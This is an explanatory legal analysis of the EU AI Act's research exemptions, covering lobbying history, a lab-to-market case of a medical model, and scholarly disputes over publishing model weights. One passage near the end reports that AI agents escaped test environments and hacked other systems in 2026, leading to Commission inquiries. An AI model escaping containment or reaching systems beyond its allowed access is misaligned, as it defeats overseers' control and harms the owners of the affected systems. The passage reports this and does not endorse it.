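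Portugal raised a more specific concern in a second working paper of the same title, dated 8 November. Researchers regularly upload AI models to public repositories, and the law might treat them, or the people who run the repositories, as regulated parties. Portugal recommended that the definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service" exclude the use of AI systems for internal research and development. This exclusion would not quite have solved the problem, since uploading a model to a public site is not internal use. The presidency left it out of the definitions, but its sole-purpose exemption gave much the same protection to systems that a laboratory uses only for research. Uploading remained a problem, though the open-source exemption later eased it for some systems.

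Denmark and Bulgaria did not ask for a research exclusion in their comments on Article 2. Denmark asked to exclude defence and national security, and Bulgaria asked to exclude public security.

No known document connects CLAIRE to Belgium's comment. CLAIRE has its legal seat in Belgium and had sent the Commission its feedback on the draft three months earlier, so it could have influenced the comment. But Belgium has several large research universities, and its government could easily have thought of this without CLAIRE.

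In December, about two weeks after the Council's compromise text, the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities, then an association of 21 universities, published its *Proposals for the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Guild wanted the protection in recital 16 to extend to research on the other kinds of banned AI, and to move into the articles "for the sake of legal clarity". It did not request a general research exemption. In its view, the Commission had no ambition to impose obligations on research. The Guild was evidently responding to the Commission's proposal, because the sentence it wanted to extend was no longer in the Council's draft.

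The final Act goes beyond this request, because research that falls under Article 2(6) or 2(8) is exempt from the whole law, not just its bans. But the Council had written most of this before the Guild published, so the Guild can at most have encouraged the institutions to keep it.

The Guild's other main concern was paperwork. Applicants for EU research grants already had to report ethical risks, and the Guild did not want them to also have to prove that every AI system in a project complied with the Act. The Act imposes no such duty on applicants, although it does not stop funders from asking for such proof. The Guild also proposed that universities take part in the regulatory sandboxes and that academic researchers advise on changes to the definition of AI.

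The case of Susan Hommerson, the Eindhoven official who went to Parliament in February 2023, is harder to judge. She told TU/e that the draft said something like "not applicable unless", so that the exemption "isn't really an exemption at all". Her colleague Wim Nuijten, scientific director of the university's AI institute, said the "unless" referred to research that ends up in a product, which is the kind Eindhoven does. His description matches the condition in the Council's 2021 text and the industry committee's 2022 opinion, but the Council had dropped that condition in its general approach two months before the visit.

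The university's article of November 2023 overstates the outcome when it says that the draft Act by then included the total exemption Hommerson had requested. The exemption did not cover real-world testing, and duties still began with a product's release. Hommerson herself said there that stricter rules apply to tests in real life, and that whoever manufactures or deploys a model must still comply. But Parliament did replace the condition she objected to, some time between its committee's opinion and the vote four months after her visit. Of all the documented requests from research bodies, hers most closely matches a later change in the wording. She may have helped to bring that change about, but Parliament's negotiators could also have taken the idea from the Council's text or from other lobbyists, and the only account of the visit comes from her own university.

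| Who asked, and when | Request | Already in a draft? | What the Act says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, November 2021 | Exclude research activities on AI | No | Excludes them until release, except for real-world testing |
| Portugal, November 2021 | Keep internal research use out of both market definitions | No | Exempts research-only systems through Article 2(6) instead |
| The Guild, December 2021 | Protect research on all banned kinds of AI, in the articles | Mostly, in the Council's text of November 2021 | Exempts such research from the whole Act under Articles 2(6) and 2(8) |
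| Hommerson of TU/e, February 2023 | Exempt research totally | Nearly, in the Council's text of December 2022 | Exempts research before release, whatever it leads to, but not real-world testing |
| LAION and its signatories, April 2023 | Exempt open models from rules meant for closed services, where appropriate | Not in the Council's text | Exempts open-source systems with large exceptions, and gives open general-purpose models partial relief |

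## Do the exemptions spare academic laboratories the burden?

The exemptions spare academic laboratories the burden for most work that ends with a paper, but they do not cover trials on patients, and they end when a group releases a product. AI researchers also routinely publish their trained models along with their papers, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act then applies. The analyses so far rely on the wording of the law and hypothetical cases, so the amount of paperwork is unknown.

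### One model, from the laboratory to the market

Suppose a university group trains a model to find lung tumours on CT scans and hopes that doctors will eventually use it. While the group trains and tests the model on stored scans, the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8) frees it from duties under the AI Act, although data protection law still applies. The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) is less reliable because the group hopes the model will be used on patients. Article 2(8) applies despite that aim until the system reaches the market or enters service.

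The group would still be unwise to ignore the Act at this stage. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) notes that developers in practice have to start planning for compliance during the research. A group that never recorded which hospital supplied which scans will struggle to reconstruct this for the technical documentation three years later.

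Next, the group publishes its paper and uploads the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to a public repository. This probably does not trigger the high-risk duties, because they apply to AI systems and a file of weights is only a model. If the group adds a web page where visitors can upload a scan and get a diagnosis, it is offering a system, because it has combined the model with a user interface. The Article 2(8) exemption then stops applying if offering the page counts as placing the system on the market, which is disputed.

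The open-source exemption would not help with the web page, because it does not cover high-risk systems. A medical device is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for class IIa and above. *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare* puts most medical AI in those classes.

If a hospital then tries the system on patients, the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer applies, because it does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The group needs a testing plan, an authority's approval, the patients' informed consent, oversight and a time limit. Article 60 sets out this procedure. It originally covered only the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2026, extends it to medical devices. Other laws on testing medical devices continue to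 apply.

A study may fall under these rules even if doctors never see the results. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, discuss a system that runs silently in a hospital, sending live data to the laboratory but showing nothing to the people treating the patients. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. They argue that if the purpose is diagnosis, a silent run may still count as such a test, whereas a check of the hardware or the data transfer may still count as development. Their reading fits the definition, but under it a study that cannot affect anyone's treatment may need the same consent and approval as one that can.

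The doctors may want to keep using the program after the trial, but routine use would put it into service and end the exemption. If the group belongs to the hospital, medical device law offers a partial exemption. According to *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, a hospital can use a device it made itself without a conformity assessment if it has safety and quality standards in place, works on a non-industrial scale and cannot meet its patients' needs with an equivalent device on the market. Such a program might also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties, because high-risk status depends on whether a device needs outside assessment. But the hospital could lose this option once a company sells an equivalent device, as happens next in this example.

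The university licenses the program to a spin-off, which sells it under its own name and becomes the provider, with all the duties for high-risk systems. The earlier research stays exempt. The university keeps one obligation. Article 25 requires anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers who make their components public under an open-source licence do not have this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

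Under the omnibus, the high-risk duties for medical devices do not start until 2 August 2028. Until then, medical device law is likely to be the greater burden. If the spin-off lawfully sells its first unit before that date, it can keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### Is publishing a model the same as marketing it?

Wernick and Meding, of the University of Tübingen, argue that free uploads to sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face may count as placing on the market, since a commercial activity need not involve payment. They think Article 2(6) covers use inside the laboratory or by a direct collaborator, but perhaps not publication, because it mentions only putting into service. They also worry that an upload could end the protection of Article 2(8) for a whole project while the research is still under way. Universities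 could face fines of up to 15 million euros for breaking the high-risk rules and 35 million for banned practices, though these fines are aimed mainly at companies.

Academic publishing may count as commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, this depends case by case on how regularly someone supplies a product, the kind of product and producer, and the supplier's intentions. A non-profit organisation can be acting commercially, but charities and hobbyists who supply something occasionally are not. Wernick and Meding think the concept is broad enough to include researchers who publish as part of their job.

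One of their reasons is that the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. This does not prove much, since a public authority can become a provider without any commercial activity, by using its own system. They also point out that the Act exempts non-professional use, but that exception is for people who use AI systems, so we can infer little from it about those who supply them.

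The risk from an ordinary upload is therefore probably smaller than the title of Wernick and Meding's paper suggests. A doctoral student who uploads weights once, with no company involved, looks more like the Blue Guide's hobbyist than a software vendor. A laboratory that releases a new version every few months with an industrial partner is at greater risk. Wernick and Meding are right that neither the student nor the laboratory can be certain.

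Meszaros and colleagues assume that a system placed on the market solely for research is exempt. The Act's wording better supports Wernick and Meding's narrower reading, but the difference matters only if the upload was a commercial activity.

Two of Wernick and Meding's other arguments are weaker. They quote a dictionary definition of research as "systematic investigation" to suggest that uploading a model may not be part of it. But other scientists use published models to check the results, and most would call that checking research. Wernick and Meding also claim that the exemptions do not cover banned kinds of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Articles 2(6) and 2(8), since neither makes an exception for the bans.

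Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation so that researchers are clearly free to publish. To protect consumers, the publications could carry a label saying they do not yet comply with the Act. They also want public research institutions to get the same support as small companies. In the meantime, they advise researchers to publish models rather than complete systems, to state that a model is only for scientific research and not for high-risk uses, and to make everyone who downloads it accept those terms.

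Such a notice has some legal force. Under Article 25, a company that turns somebody else's published system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then help the company with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

But a group that follows this advice and restricts its system to research gives up the open-source exemption, because an open-source licence has to let people use the software for any purpose. Wernick and Meding do not discuss this drawback. The advice also does little to help the tumour group because, as they warn, developers should not rely on disclaimers for something they intend to commercialise.

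Publishing only the weights does not help with general-purpose models either, since the Act regulates those models directly. The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release, and recital 109 indicates that people who develop models for scientific research should not bear the duties. Wernick and Meding find both provisions vague, and the same question about uploads arises.

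*Position: EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, the version of their paper listed for the 2026 ICML conference, emphasizes this conflict more and argues that publishing research may void the exemptions. NeurIPS, another major AI conference, encourages authors to publish their models and code. If Wernick and Meding are right, researchers who follow that advice may lose the legal protection they had while writing the paper.

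### When is research the only purpose?

Even groups that publish nothing may use systems that Article 2(6) does not exempt. Meszaros and colleagues point out that a system must be both developed and put into service solely for research to qualify. A company's diagnostic program does not meet the development condition even if a university buys it only for research, but the university does not take on a provider's duties just by running it.

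In their harder case, a group begins to develop a melanoma detector for patients, then changes its mind and finishes it purely as a research tool. On a literal reading, the group cannot use the exemption, even though no patient will ever depend on the program. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this result, since it protects nobody.

The opposite change is more common. Researchers often cannot tell at the start whether their work will have a commercial use, and some funders insist on an industrial partner even for projects with no clear application. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model developed exclusively for research loses its exemption retroactively if it turns out to be valuable elsewhere. Article 2(8) should settle most of that question, since it protects the earlier work anyway. They raise a more serious problem with free models for disaster response or disease prediction.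 If giving one to a government counts as real-world use, the researchers could face the full set of duties even with no commercial motive.

Other legal scholars have come to similar conclusions. Michèle Finck, who holds the chair for law and AI at the University of Tübingen, published the editorial *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* in GRUR International in 2025. According to the university's summary, Finck finds the exemptions ambiguous and difficult to apply, and calls for clearer guidance on interpreting them. Kostov (2026) finds it remarkable that a regulation can exclude scientific research completely and still seem to protect it too little, and attributes this to the words "sole purpose", which separate science from product-oriented research.

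Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, compare the Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR's special rules for science were also meant to give researchers flexibility, but Bizzaro and Napolitano think these rules often created bureaucratic hurdles, especially for smaller institutions. They ask for detailed guidelines and "safe harbours", conditions under which researchers can be sure they comply. Their claim that the Act's exemptions depend on an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research is less convincing, because companies can use both exemptions.

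Nearly everyone who has written on the subject wants clarification, but the critics are not all independent. Wernick, Meding and Finck work in the same small field at the same university, and Bizzaro and Napolitano cite all three. Meszaros and colleagues, who work in Leuven and at Stanford, provide better evidence that the complaint is widespread.

### Could companies abuse the exemptions?

Clarifying the exemptions could also widen them, and some lawyers fear that they are already too generous. Liane Colonna raised this concern in the title of a 2023 study, *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?* Regulatory arbitrage means using gaps in the law to avoid its stricter rules, for instance by presenting product development as science. Wernick and Meding describe Colonna's study as the most thorough one on the exemptions. They accept that an overly generous reading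 would weaken companies' obligations, citing the study and a commentary by Emre Kazim and colleagues on the Council's compromise text.

The boundary is hard to police because research units at companies such as Google and Meta do work similar to a university's. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators would let a unit such as Google Health use the scientific research exemption in certain circumstances. Meszaros and colleagues describe several hypothetical ways a developer could pass off a real-world test as laboratory work. They think these are unlikely to work because the Act also covers systems outside the EU whose output affects people inside it, though an authority would still have to find out about the test.

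A company would gain little from the label for an ordinary product. The duties begin at release anyway, so the company could at most delay the cost of compliance or run an unapproved trial. It has more to gain with a system it never releases, because Article 2(8) sets no limit on how long a company can go on testing.

This came into dispute in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as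 soon as that month.

The lawyers have a point, because Article 2(8) protects testing before release no matter who does it. It is less clear whether the protection lasts once a company's own staff use a system for their daily work, since an organisation's own use can count as putting a system into service. It is also doubtful whether a test still counts as laboratory work once an agent has reached other people's computers. A narrow reading of the exemption, written with the largest AI companies in mind, could also restrict universities, because they rely on the same paragraph.

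### The law in 2026

The EU could have used the Digital Omnibus on AI to settle these questions but did not. The text changes two paragraphs of Article 2 and adds a new one, but leaves paragraphs 6 and 8 as they were. According to a Council note dated 17 June 2026, Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and the Council had already undertaken to approve it.

The omnibus makes compliance easier for companies. It lets small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", use simplified technical documentation. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises may also simplify their quality management. The tumour group's spin-off could benefit from this. The omnibus does not extend the relief to universities as such, although Wernick and Meding had proposed doing so. It gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a regulatory sandbox running, so a laboratory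 that wants to test under supervision may have to wait.

In February 2026, the Federation of German Industries had called for wider exemptions that would include real-world testing before release. Its position paper on the omnibus, BDI (2026), proposed that the Act should not apply to AI "insofar as" somebody places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it solely for scientific research and development. This would solve two of the problems above by exempting models published for research and the abandoned melanoma detector, whose original purpose would no longer matter. But a company could also sell a diagnostic program under a research label, and the authorities would have to prove that its customers were using it for something else.

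Guidance from the Commission would be quicker than another amendment. Its web page on AI research, which Wernick and Meding quote, states that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before AI is "marketed or put into operation". The page repeats the rule but does not explain whether an upload counts as marketing. In July 2025 the Commission also issued guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. Bizzaro and Napolitano cite them in discussing a related risk, that a laboratory may become a provider itself if it fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further for a new task).

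Two of the critics, Finck and Meding, now advise the bodies that apply the Act. In July 2026 the University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) announced that Finck had joined the Scientific Panel, which concentrates on general-purpose AI, and that Meding would represent the institute on the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on the whole Act. The Forum is the more natural place to raise the question of published models, but it can only give advice.
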